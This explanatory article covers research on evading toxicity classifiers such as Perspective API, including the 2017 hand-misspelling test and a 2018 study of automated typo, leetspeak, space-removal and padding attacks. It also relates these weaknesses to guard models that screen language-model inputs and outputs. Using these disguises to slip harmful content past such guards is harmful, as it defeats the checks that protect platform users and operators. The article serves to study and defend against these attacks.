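# Evasion of toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API, and what it predicted about language-model guards

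## What toxicity classifiers and language-model guards do

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive, rude or hateful. News sites, game platforms and social networks use these classifiers because they receive more comments than their moderators can read. The best known is Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened in 2017. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) A guard model does a similar job for language models, the systems behind chatbots, by checking whether to block a user's request or the language model's answer. People try to evade both classifiers and guards by changing a text so that it gets through but its intended reader still understands it. From 2017 onward, researchers showed that misspelling, odd spacing, padding or rewording was often enough to defeat a toxicity classifier,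 and guards have since shown some of the same weaknesses.

### From text to score to decision

A toxicity classifier cuts the text into units called tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A neural network combines these lists into a single number, z, and the logistic function converts z into a score between 0 and 1: s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives 0.9.

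Toxicity classifiers learn what is toxic from people's judgments. For Perspective, according to the copy of Jigsaw's developer documentation in ModsysML's *Google*, between three and ten raters tagged each training comment, and the label was the share who found it toxic, so six out of ten gave a label of 0.6. Training then adjusts the network to bring its scores close to the labels. For a later Perspective model, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, measured the distance between score and label with the cross-entropy loss, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], where s is the score and y is the label. When y is 0.6, the loss is lowest when s is also 0.6, so a well-trained model estimates the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. It learns to do this from wording alone, which is why attackers target the wording.

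To act on a classifier's scores, a site needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a text. In an invented example of ten comments, four are abusive and score 0.95, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.41, and six are harmless and score 0.88, 0.61, 0.30, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, the site flags three comments, two of them abusive. It makes one false alarm (a harmless text flagged) and two missed detections (abusive texts passed). Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives two false alarms and one missed detection, while raising it to 0.9 gives no false alarms and three missed detections. No threshold sorts all ten correctly, because one harmless comment scores higher than three of the abusive ones.

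Research on classifiers often reports two summary figures, F1 and AUC-ROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are abusive, and recall, the share of abusive texts that the site flags. At a threshold of 0.8, the example has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/4, so its F1 is 0.57. AUC-ROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. In the example, the harmful text scores higher in 20 of the 24 possible pairs, which gives 0.83, while guessing would give 0.5. An evader only needs to get a text below the threshold, whatever the classifier's F1 or AUC-ROC. If someone respells one word in the comment that scored 0.84 and the score drops to 0.79, the comment passes, although the classifier still rates it as probably abusive. Studies of evasion therefore often report an evasion rate, the share of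 altered harmful texts that the classifier passes.

Real classifiers also give harmless comments high scores. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, in Scientific American, reports that its authors' own models scored "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" as 99.7 percent toxic. In August 2017, Perspective gave "I am a man" 0.20 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87, according to scores reprinted in Jiang and Vosoughi's *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). Identity words had appeared mostly in abusive training comments, and the model had learned to associate them with abuse. A site that lowers its threshold to catch disguised abuse will also flag more harmless comments like these.

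Systems differ in what they do with text that scores above the threshold. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes Talk, a comment system for news sites with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scored higher got a warning and a chance to edit. If the new version scored below 0.8, Talk published it; otherwise it went to a moderator. This is a sensible way to encourage politeness, but it also lets an evader see at once that a disguise has failed. Jigsaw (2021) cited a study by the comment platform OpenWeb in which, among commenters who edited their language, 44.7 percent replaced or removed offensive words and 7.6 percent rewrote the whole comment. Nearly half of the editors did neither, and some of them may have respelled the insult, though Jigsaw gave no count.

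The score is harder to interpret than it looks. Jigsaw's documentation, as reproduced by ModsysML, says that 0.9 means nine in ten people would call the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, which no real forum resembles. If 90% of the comments scoring 0.9 in such a collection were toxic, that score would be nine times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. On a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, a comment scoring 0.9 would then have 9-to-19 odds of being toxic, or about a one-in-three chance.

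### What a misspelling does to the tokens

Tokenization, the splitting of text into units, determines how much of a disguised word the network can still use. The table shows a mildly rude word and its leetspeak version, which replaces letters with digits or symbols that resemble them.

| Unit | "stupid" | "stup1d" |
|---|---|---|
| Words | stupid | (unknown word) |
| Word pieces | stupid | stu · p · 1 · d |
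| Characters | s · t · u · p · i · d | s · t · u · p · 1 · d |
| Bytes | 115 · 116 · 117 · 112 · 105 · 100 | 115 · 116 · 117 · 112 · 49 · 100 |

The word-piece split is illustrative, since every model has its own vocabulary of pieces.

A classifier with a fixed list of words replaces "stup1d" with the same placeholder it uses for a rare surname or a typing error, so the insult is lost completely. Models such as Google's BERT use word pieces, which keep some of the letters, but the network then receives four fragments that appeared in thousands of harmless places in its training data and only rarely together as an insult. If a classifier takes characters or bytes as input, only one position in six changes. Characters and bytes are equivalent for plain English letters but differ for look-alike characters. A Cyrillic "о" in place of a Latin "o" is still one character, but it takes two bytes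 instead of one.

Lees and colleagues blamed fixed vocabularies for earlier models' weakness against misspellings, emojis and words disguised with them, and built their Perspective model to read bytes instead. Reading bytes preserves the characters in a disguised word, but the model must still learn in training that a "1" can stand for an "i".

### Who has to understand the message

People who disguise insults to get them past comment moderation have to keep them readable, because an insult only works if its target understands it. This gives defenders some hope. If an ordinary reader can still understand the disguised insult, a good enough model ought to be able to as well.

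A guard on a language model's input is in a different situation because the text is meant for another model and need not be legible to a person. An evasion succeeds if the guard passes the text and the language model still recovers the request. Any disguise that the language model can interpret and the guard cannot will therefore work, and there are likely to be many such disguises when the guard is much smaller than the model it protects. On the output side, a person does read the text, but it is often the person who requested it and so has good reason to decipher it.

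Guards come in three kinds, and they stand in quite different relations to this gap.

Some language-model guards are small fine-tuned text classifiers, which makes them essentially toxicity classifiers. Developers take a small network already trained on general text and train it further on labelled prompts or answers, so that it returns a score. These guards typically have between tens of millions and a few hundred million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which looks for attempts to override a language model's instructions, has versions with 22 and 86 million. Celadon, the model recommended in *Toxicity Scorer*, a comparison by the software vendor Weights & Biases, has 144 million. The late Perspective models of Lees and colleagues had 102 and 268 million. The smallest guards are therefore about as large as the last generation of toxicity classifiers,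 or smaller, so their size gives no reason to expect them to do better on disguised text.

Other guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained or simply prompted to act as judges. They take the text and a written policy as input and generate a verdict in words on whether the text violates the policy. The probability of the answer word can serve as a score. Llama Guard 3 comes with 1 or 8 billion parameters and ShieldGemma with 2, 9 or 27 billion, and an operator can also prompt a general-purpose model of any size. Larger models contain more information about how people write but cost more to run for each message. Greater size does not always make such a guard a better toxicity classifier. Weights & Biases found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard did badly on a public set of toxic comments, but offered no explanation. One possible reason is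 that detecting rudeness is a different task from detecting breaches of a safety policy.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model produces at each layer as it processes a message. In its simplest form, the probe computes a score s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the list of activations at one point, w is a list of weights of equal length and b is a constant. For a model whose lists are 4,096 numbers long, the probe has 4,097 parameters. Running it takes almost no extra computation because the language model has already processed the text. If the model has worked out what a disguised request means, h may contain some trace of that meaning, but experiments are needed to show whether a given probe detects it. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals.

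### Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Much of the evidence about evasion comes from attacks on one product, Perspective, which Jigsaw launched on 23 February 2017. Fortune (2017) described it as an affordable way for websites that had given up on comments to host debate again. Jigsaw counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive readers out of the conversation. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) named the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia as test partners. Moderators at the Times reviewed about 11,000 comments a day, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Within days of the launch, outside researchers had lowered Perspective's scores by misspelling rude words.

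The service still grew, and by February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw, and the gaming platform FACEIT was using its scores to issue warnings and bans. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages and additional scores for insults, threats and other categories. Around 2021, Jigsaw's engineers noticed spikes in traffic, which OODA Loop's *Google’s Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI* (2023) traces to companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic sending in text in bulk to find out how toxic their language models were.

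Academic researchers came to depend on Perspective too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for testing detection models, 50 to measure online discourse, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to grade what the models write. Their main complaint is circularity. If Perspective is used both to filter the training data and to grade the resulting model, the grade cannot show what the filter wrongly removed, and both steps miss the same abuse. They also cite other researchers' finding that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit absent from the published documentation, so abuse placed after that point would have escaped detection without any disguise. Their position paper is fair to Perspective. They concede that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much,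 while closed competitors escape the same scrutiny.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without version numbers and without announcing every change, which makes attacks from different years hard to compare. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts, mainly the sentence beginnings in RealToxicityPrompts, which Perspective had scored before September 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, 21,744 of these prompts were toxic by the published scores and 11,676 by the February 2023 scores. (That is a fall of 46 percent, though the paper's text gives 49.) Some of the changes were clear improvements. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one containing the spelling "mothafuckers" rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

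The same retraining changed a ranking of language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs, although its text had not changed.

The same drift affects evasion rates. Suppose a misspelling attack gets 40 percent of abusive comments past Perspective in one year and 60 percent three years later. The attack may have improved, or the model may have begun to score everything lower, as it did with those prompts, whose average fell from 0.29 to 0.19. A drop in the rate is just as ambiguous, because Jigsaw may have trained on the examples that the first study published. Comparisons within one study are much more reliable, provided the researchers scored the original and the altered text at about the same time. Only large differences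 between studies deserve much trust.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026. It gave this date in a late July notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Hartmann and colleagues repeated it at the end of August or later. The notice cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this sort and offers users no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to check old results on those texts. But the archive cannot score new misspellings, so after December nobody outside Google will be able to rerun the attacks on the model itself.

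## The 2017 misspelling test of Google's Perspective

Perspective launched with a demonstration page where anyone could type a comment and see its toxicity score at once. A day later, on 24 February 2017, four electrical engineers used that page to attack it. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive phrases that Jigsaw itself offered there as samples, respelled the rude words by hand and typed the phrases back in. The nine scores had ranged from 79 to 91 percent. After the edits they ranged from 2 to 20 percent. (The page gave percentages, so 84 percent is the same as a score of 0.84.)

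### Nine phrases, edited by hand

The samples dealt with climate change, Brexit and the US election. Hosseini and colleagues could see the scores but not the network or its training comments, so they worked by trial and error, altering a word, checking the score and trying something else if it hadn't dropped far enough. They used four kinds of edit: a dot between two letters, a doubled letter, two letters swapped, and spaces between all the letters. Six of the nine phrases contain a dot. The spaces appear only once, in "S c r e w you trump supporters", which fell from 79 to 17 percent. Three of the mildest phrases give a fair idea of the rest:

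| Original phrase | Score | Respelled word | New score | Score with "not" added instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | stuipd | 17% | 83% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | 86% | st.upid | 2% | 74% |
| "... If you think differently you're an idiot" (after a sentence on climate change) | 84% | idiiot | 20% | 73% |

The average score over all nine fell from 85 to 14 percent. A site with a threshold of 50 percent would have flagged every original and passed every respelled version.

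Hosseini and colleagues kept trying edits until one worked, so their nine successes out of nine show that a patient person can find a working edit, but not how often a given edit works. They don't report how many attempts they needed. With only nine phrases, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 72 percent even if the phrases had been a random sample of abusive comments. They weren't random. They were short and mostly relied on one or two rude words, which probably made them easier to disguise than a long rant with hostility in every line. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately varied the words and the types of error instead of looking for the lowest score, so they could probably have lowered some of the scores further.

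The test also didn't measure whether people could still read the edited phrases. That hardly matters for these nine, since anyone can see that "idiiot" is an insult, but it would matter for a claim about edits in general.

### Why one edit works in many sentences

Hosseini and colleagues observed that an edit that lowered the score of one phrase was likely to lower the score of another phrase containing the same word. An attacker could therefore build a dictionary with a working misspelling for each insult, and others could copy it and use it without further testing. However, the published evidence for this is thin. The researchers don't report how often edits transferred, and only one edit, "st.upid", recurs exactly in their table. It lowered one phrase's score from 86 to 2 percent and, together with "ig.norant", another's from 91 to 11 percent.

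Perspective gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34 percent. The researchers don't explain this, but a fixed word list would produce it, since it would turn both "stuipd" and a random string of letters into the same placeholder. A misspelling missing from the list would become that placeholder in every sentence, which would also explain why the edits transfer between sentences. The respelled phrases scored below 34 percent, presumably because the harmless words around the placeholder lowered the score.

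One finding doesn't fit this explanation as well. Perspective was "somewhat robust" when Hosseini and colleagues altered the rude words at random. If every misspelling turned into the same placeholder, random edits should have worked about as well as chosen ones. Perhaps the word list already included the more common misspellings. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, reports that spelling variations are very common in online discussions, especially in expletives. A misspelling that appeared often enough in the training comments could have its own entry in the list and its own association with abuse. The attacker would then need a spelling rare enough to be missing from the list, and might have to try several.

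This remains a guess about the 2017 model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed standard fact sheets for machine-learning systems and used Perspective as an example, lists the model as a convolutional neural network, a type that scans short runs of neighbouring units. The fact sheet does not specify whether those units were words or characters. A simple check would have been to score the same sentence twice, each time with a different misspelling of "stupid". Identical scores would have pointed strongly to a placeholder. The researchers report no such comparison, and Jigsaw has long since replaced the model.

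Jigsaw had some evidence before the launch that spelling mattered. Thain and Dixon, who worked there, and Wulczyn, of the Wikimedia Foundation, had compared classifiers based on runs of neighbouring words with ones based on runs of neighbouring characters. The character-based classifiers scored higher in all four comparisons. The widest gap in AUC-ROC was 0.962 against 0.946, and Wulczyn and colleagues suspected that tolerance of odd spelling was the reason. A misspelled word can keep some of its character runs. For example, "idiiot" still contains "idi" and "iot" from "idiot", though "stuipd" keeps only "stu" from "stupid". The gains were small, but the comparisons used ordinary Wikipedia comments, written mostly by people who had no classifier to evade.

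### Negated phrases and false alarms

Hosseini and colleagues also tested for false alarms by inserting "not" into the nine phrases with their normal spelling, as in "It's not stupid and wrong". The negated phrases still scored between 65 and 84 percent. These scores are false alarms rather than evasion, because the phrases were no longer insults. Some of the phrases are clumsy ("Will not screw you trump supporters"), and a few readers might find it condescending to hear that they are not an idiot, but a score of 73 percent is much too high for that.

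Adding "not" lowered each score by 6 to 15 points but didn't reverse any of them. MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017), published on the day of the experiment, described a reporter's own trials. "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat" scored 79 percent. Adding "not" after "are" makes the sentence far more hostile, yet it lowered the score to 60. The word seems to have reduced scores modestly whatever it did to the meaning. The same reporter got 81 percent for "Rape is a horrible crime" and 21 percent for "The Holocaust never happened", which needed no disguise because it contains no rude words.

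A site could not have set a good threshold for both the misspelled and the negated phrases. Any threshold between 20 and 65 percent would have passed all nine misspelled insults and flagged all nine negated phrases. Every negated phrase, though harmless, scored higher than every misspelled insult, so the AUC-ROC across the 81 pairs is 0. This shows how far the scores depended on the presence of particular words, but it doesn't estimate how Perspective did on ordinary comments, because the researchers had picked the misspellings for their low scores. The weakness also lasted, and *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) still reports a score of 0.80 for the first of the negated phrases.

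### Three defences and a counting problem

Hosseini and colleagues proposed three defences and had doubts about two of them. The first was adversarial training, in which developers add altered versions of toxic words to the training data with their original labels, so that the network learns that "idiiot" is as rude as "idiot". They thought this might help, but training on every variant of every word seemed impractical to them.

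It is worth counting the variants. The word "stupid" has six different letters. An attacker can put a dot in any of the 5 gaps, double any of the 6 letters, swap any of the 5 neighbouring pairs, or space out the whole word in 1 way:

5 + 6 + 5 + 1 = 17 variants.

For a word of n different letters, the total is 3n − 1. Counting the original spelling, "stupid" has 18 forms, so a sentence with three such words has 18³ = 5,832 versions. These counts assume at most one edit per word and swaps only between neighbouring letters, as in "stuipd", the only swap in the paper. If any two letters can be swapped, there are 15 possible swaps instead of 5, so each word has 28 forms and the sentence has 21,952 versions. An attacker who can put dots in several gaps at once gets 31 dotted forms of "stupid".

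However, a defender doesn't have to train a network on all 5,832 sentences. If the network treats the three words more or less independently, it can cover them all by learning the 17 variants of each word, or 51 spellings. A network that reads characters may need fewer, because it can apply what it learns from some doubled letters to others. For the same reason, an attacker can test the words one at a time and needs at most 51 trials, plus the originals, to find out which edits work.

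The more serious difficulty is that the list of possible edits is open-ended. The paper used a dot, but a hyphen, an asterisk or a digit that looks like a letter would also leave the word readable, and each new trick adds another batch of spellings. An attacker needs only one that the defender hasn't covered. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, was less pessimistic about adversarial training. He told the BBC, in *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*, that Jigsaw would probably start adding such examples to its training set.

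The second proposal was to run a spell-checker before the classifier. Hosseini and colleagues expected it to detect many of the altered words but warned that it could increase false alarms. They don't explain how, but a checker that doesn't know the surname Moran might change it to "moron". A checker can also miss the insult if it treats the dot in "st.upid" as a break between words, because the fragment "upid" is closer in spelling to "cupid" than to "stupid".

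The third was to temporarily block users whose comments had failed the threshold several times. An attacker needs failed attempts to learn what works, so limiting them ought to slow the learning down. The paper doesn't question this defense, but its findings give a reason to, because a person with a ready-made dictionary doesn't need to fail on the site at all. The researchers had experimented on Jigsaw's public page, where a news site's moderators would never have known about it. Blocking makes most sense against people who improvise their insults in the comment box, who are probably the majority, but it does little against someone who compiles a list or copies one.

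### Jigsaw's response

CJ Adams, Jigsaw's product manager for Perspective, welcomed the research in a statement given to Ars Technica and reproduced in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017). He called Perspective "very early-stage technology" and conceded that it could only detect patterns similar to the toxic examples in its training data. He also invited researchers to submit corrections through the API so that Jigsaw could use them to improve the model.

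Perspective's demonstration page accepted feedback on scores, so users could report "idiiot" as an insult. Hosseini and colleagues warned that attackers could also use this feedback for poisoning, which means corrupting the training data. Someone who repeatedly reported "idiot" as harmless might teach the next version of the model to give it a low score. The researchers did not try this, and they had no way of knowing whether Jigsaw checked the suggestions before using them.

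Jigsaw has also warned about Perspective's limits itself, so it would be unfair to say the test exposed something Jigsaw had hidden. Conversation AI's *Research overview*, the project page for the research effort behind Perspective, advises against using the API for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors", and lists both missed patterns and false alarms. The fact sheet in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* also rules out fully automated moderation.

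Human moderators are a better remedy for false alarms than for evasion. When Perspective flags "you're not an idiot", a moderator reads the comment and lets it through. But when Perspective gives "They are st.upid and ig.norant with no class" a score of 11 percent, a moderator may never see the comment. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the New York Times planned to use Perspective for a first pass over all its comments, automatically flagging abusive ones for its moderators. A disguised insult with a low score could then get through without anyone reading it, unless the newspaper also checked a sample of low-scoring comments.

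The study's senior researcher, Radha Poovendran, argued in the University of Washington's announcement that engineers usually build machine-learning systems to perform well in benign settings, and that deploying them among people who want to subvert them can have "devastating consequences". That is strong language for a test of nine misspelled comments, but the complaint is reasonable, because trolls will try to evade a tool built to stop them. Jigsaw did improve the model. When Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, made the same edits to the same nine phrases, Perspective's scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94.

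## Seven hate-speech classifiers under attack in 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues, at Aalto University in Finland and the University of Padua, rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from four earlier papers and attacked each one in six ways. They used programs to edit every hateful text in several test sets, whereas Hosseini and colleagues had edited nine phrases by hand and tried them on a single product. The classifiers' designs and training data were public, so the results are easier to explain than Perspective's scores.

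### Two character models and five word models

Two of the seven classifiers take characters as input. They come from *Ex Machina*, the study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, and were trained on about 116,000 comments, of which 13,590 contained an attack. *Hate Speech Detection* (Pajola, 2018), a master's thesis by one of the researchers, describes how they work. A program finds the 10,000 most common runs of one to five characters in the training comments. For each new comment, it counts how often each run occurs, gives less weight to runs that appear in many comments, and scales the numbers so that their squares add up to 1. One classifier, a logistic regression, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The other first passes the numbers through three layers of 50 units. The extra layers made almost no difference, and the two classifiers agreed on 98.85 percent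 of the test comments.

The five word models learned from tweets. One is a logistic regression on runs of one to three words, which classifies tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. Another is an LSTM, a network that processes a tweet word by word and keeps a running summary. The other three use a design called CNN+GRU, which scans runs of neighbouring words and passes the results to a network similar to an LSTM. These three differ only in their training data, and the smallest dataset had 414 hateful tweets.

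Gröndahl and colleagues also trained each of the four two-class designs on each of the four two-class datasets. When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, the design hardly mattered. On the Wikipedia comments, the simplest character model, a logistic regression, had a macro-averaged F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text) of 0.86, and CNN+GRU had 0.87. The researchers also tried ULMFiT, an early method that starts from a network already trained on general text, in this case 103 million words of Wikipedia. It scored below the best of the other classifiers on all three Twitter datasets, though they called this result preliminary.

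### Six automatic edits

The table shows what each program does to a short sentence. Most of the examples follow Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), the research group's account of the study.

| Edit | "I hate you" becomes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | I htae you | Swap two inner letters in words of four or more letters |
| Leetspeak | I h4t3 y0u | Replace a, e, l, o and s with 4, 3, 1, 0 and 5 |
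| Added spaces | I ha te you | Split each content word at a random point |
| Removed spaces | Ihateyou | Delete every space |
| Common words | I hate you dog cat ... | Add 10 to 50 of the 1,000 most common words in books, leaving out words like "the" |
| Harmless words | I hate you good nice ... | Add 10 to 50 words that are common in the harmless training texts |

Only the last edit requires any knowledge of the training data, and none requires access to the classifier's weights.

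The typo program leaves the first and last letters in place because psychologists had found that readers depend on them most. It swaps an inner letter, usually one near the middle of the word, with another close to it. By the formula in Pajola's thesis, "stupid" becomes "stpuid" about 72 percent of the time. These choices keep the word readable but make the misspelling easy to predict.

The next table gives F1 scores on hateful text for one character model and two word models. Each pair lists the score after the attack, then the score after adversarial training. The character model is the logistic regression on Wikipedia comments, and both word models were trained on the same collection of about 16,000 tweets.

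| Edit | Character model | CNN+GRU (words) | LSTM (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Typos | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.40 → 0.66 |
| Leetspeak | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.71 |
| Added spaces | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.64 |
| Removed spaces | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Common words | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.27 → 0.68 |
| Harmless words | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.69 |

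F1 is an awkward measure of evasion, but it's possible to convert it. The programs altered only the hateful test texts, so an attack leaves the number of false alarms unchanged. Let R be the share of hateful texts that the classifier catches and f the number of false alarms per hateful text. Then

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f), which gives R = (1 + f) × F1 / (2 − F1).

Since f is the same before and after the attack, it cancels out of the ratio between the two values of R. When the character model's F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.54, it loses about 38 percent of the attacks it used to catch. CNN+GRU loses about 92 percent of its catches to leetspeak and about 75 percent to typos.

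For adversarial training, Gröndahl and colleagues added an altered copy of every training text with its original label. This worked best against leetspeak, because their program gave each word only one disguised form. Once "5tupid" is in the vocabulary, the classifier can learn it like any other word. Typos and added spaces vary more, but enough fragments recur that training still recovered most of the lost performance.

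These recoveries are probably inflated, since the same program produced the edits for training and testing. An adaptive attacker would switch to a spelling such as "stup!d", so the 0.77 in the table is weak evidence about performance on leetspeak in general.

### What happens when the spaces disappear

A word model splits text into words at the spaces. Without spaces, "Ihateyou" is a single word that isn't in the model's vocabulary, so the model replaces the whole comment with one placeholder. Every comment disguised this way becomes the same input, so the model must either pass or flag them all. The five word models passed practically all of them, with F1 scores of 0.00 or 0.01.

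Adversarial training can't do much about removed spaces. It adds "ihateyou" to the vocabulary as a hateful word, but this helps only if somebody posts exactly the same comment again, because "ihateyouall" is a different word. With leetspeak, a model can learn a few thousand disguised words and recognise them in any sentence, but with the spaces removed it would have to learn every sentence separately. A developer could make the placeholder for unknown words count as hateful, but then a harmless one-word comment with a typo would too.

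Removing spaces hurts character models much less. Counting spaces, "I hate you" contains 40 runs of one to five characters. The 17 runs without a space, including "hate", all remain in "Ihateyou". The two character models still had F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.56.

It's odd that joining words hurt the character-based models, since splitting words didn't. Splitting "hate" into "ha te" breaks up the most telling run of characters in the sentence, while joining the words leaves it whole. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the models relied on runs that mark where words begin and end. Pajola's thesis offers some support for this. The character-based logistic regression scored "You are a child" as 92 percent toxic, and the likely cause was the run "you a", presumably because many personal attacks begin with "you are a". Deleting spaces destroys that run, but the splitting program mainly breaks up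 content words, so it would usually leave the run intact.

A simple repair for character models is to delete the spaces from every text in both training and use, so that an attacker gains nothing by adding or removing them. With this repair, F1 was 0.72 to 0.74, a drop of at most 3 points. Gröndahl and colleagues saw no comparable repair for word models.

The attack is most worrying for short insults, because people can read "Ihateyou" at a glance. The Aalto University researchers pointed out that capitals can mark the missing gaps, as in "IHateYou". All seven models convert text to lower case, so the capitals wouldn't weaken the attack. But the Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words, and few people would work through that many run together. The researchers conceded that readability suffers, but they didn't test it on readers.

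Wunderlin (2022), in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, applied a similar set of attacks to two German hate-speech detectors. The detectors held up better than the 2018 models but were still vulnerable, most of all to removing spaces between words, adding spaces between letters, and using leetspeak.

### Why harmless words hide hateful ones

Character models had no advantage against padding. Adding harmless words lowered both models' scores below 0.50, their lowest under any attack, even though every hateful word was still there and spelled normally.

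An insult padded with friendly words is still an insult, whereas a friendly comment becomes insulting once someone adds an insult to it. A classifier that weighs all the words together treats the two cases alike, so enough harmless words will outweigh the hateful ones.

An invented classifier shows how this happens. It gives each word a weight, computes z = 5 × (mean word weight) − 2, and converts z into a score with the logistic function. In a five-word comment, one insult has a weight of 6 and the other four words have a weight of 0. The mean is 6/5 = 1.2, so z is 4 and the score is 0.98. If the writer adds 20 pleasant words with a weight of −0.1 each, the mean drops to (6 − 2)/25 = 0.16 and z drops to −1.2. The score is then 0.23, low enough for the comment to pass at any ordinary threshold.

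Almost all of this drop comes from the number of words added, not from their being pleasant. If the 20 extra words each had a weight of 0, the score would still fall to 0.31, because the insult would be one word in 25 instead of one in five. The character models in the study have a milder version of this problem. They scale their numbers so that the squares add up to 1, so every added run of characters shrinks the numbers for the hateful runs.

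Spammers were padding their messages with words from ordinary correspondence long before hate-speech classifiers existed. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, measured how well this worked. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters, and 30 words were enough for a sender who could test messages on the filter first. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, partly because spammers already used them so much. Hate-speech classifiers had no such history of padding. Common words from books worked almost as well on the character models as words from the harmless training texts, so an attacker didn't need to know what was in the training data.

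Spam research had also produced some defences. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) describes filters trained so that they could not give any word a negative weight. On one collection of email, seven added words had been enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter, but such words had no effect on the new one. The restriction lowered accuracy on unaltered email from 96.5 to 82.6 percent on that collection, and from 99.7 to 93.6 percent on a second. The method works because the filter adds up the weights. The invented classifier averages them, so a ban on negative weights would only raise the padded comment's score from 0.23 to 0.31.

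Another defence is to score the comment in windows of five words and keep the highest score. The window with the original comment scores 0.98 however much padding follows it. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tested this idea on email. One of their filters split each message into two halves and flagged it if either half looked like spam. When they added 500 harmless words to half of the spam messages, the share of spam caught by this filter fell from 97 to 67 percent, while the share caught by an ordinary logistic regression fell from 99 to 57 percent. Another filter grouped the words by how typical they were of spam, regardless of position, and its share fell only from 96 to 93 percent. But it caught just 74 percent when the attacker knew the training data and added every useful harmless word to every spam message,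 and Jorgensen and colleagues regarded all their filters as defeated in practice.

Windows also produce more false alarms, because each one is another chance for an error. Suppose a harmless five-word window scores above the threshold one time in a hundred. A comment of 84 words has about 17 non-overlapping windows. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16 percent. An attacker can also spread the abuse out. Three words that weigh 2 each would score 0.98 in one window, but with four of the pleasant words after each, no window scores above 0.40.

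Gröndahl and colleagues blamed the weakness on classification itself, which they said decides by "*prevalence* instead of *presence*". They suggested treating hate speech as an anomaly in ordinary text, or going back to lists of hateful words. According to Aalto University's account, more complex models would not solve the problem. This seems too strong. The filters of Fleshman and colleagues are classifiers too, and padding didn't work on them. In the 2018 study itself, adversarial training raised the LSTM's score on text padded with harmless words from 0.15 to 0.69, close to its original 0.70. The network evidently learned to disregard most of the padding, at least when it came from the same program as the training examples.

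Padding hardly affected the three-way classifier, but this had little to do with robustness. The classifier sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and neither, and most of its training tweets were offensive. Pleasant words are evidence for "neither", but the closest alternative to "hateful" was usually "offensive", which pleasant words did not make more likely.

### "Love" and the second test of Perspective

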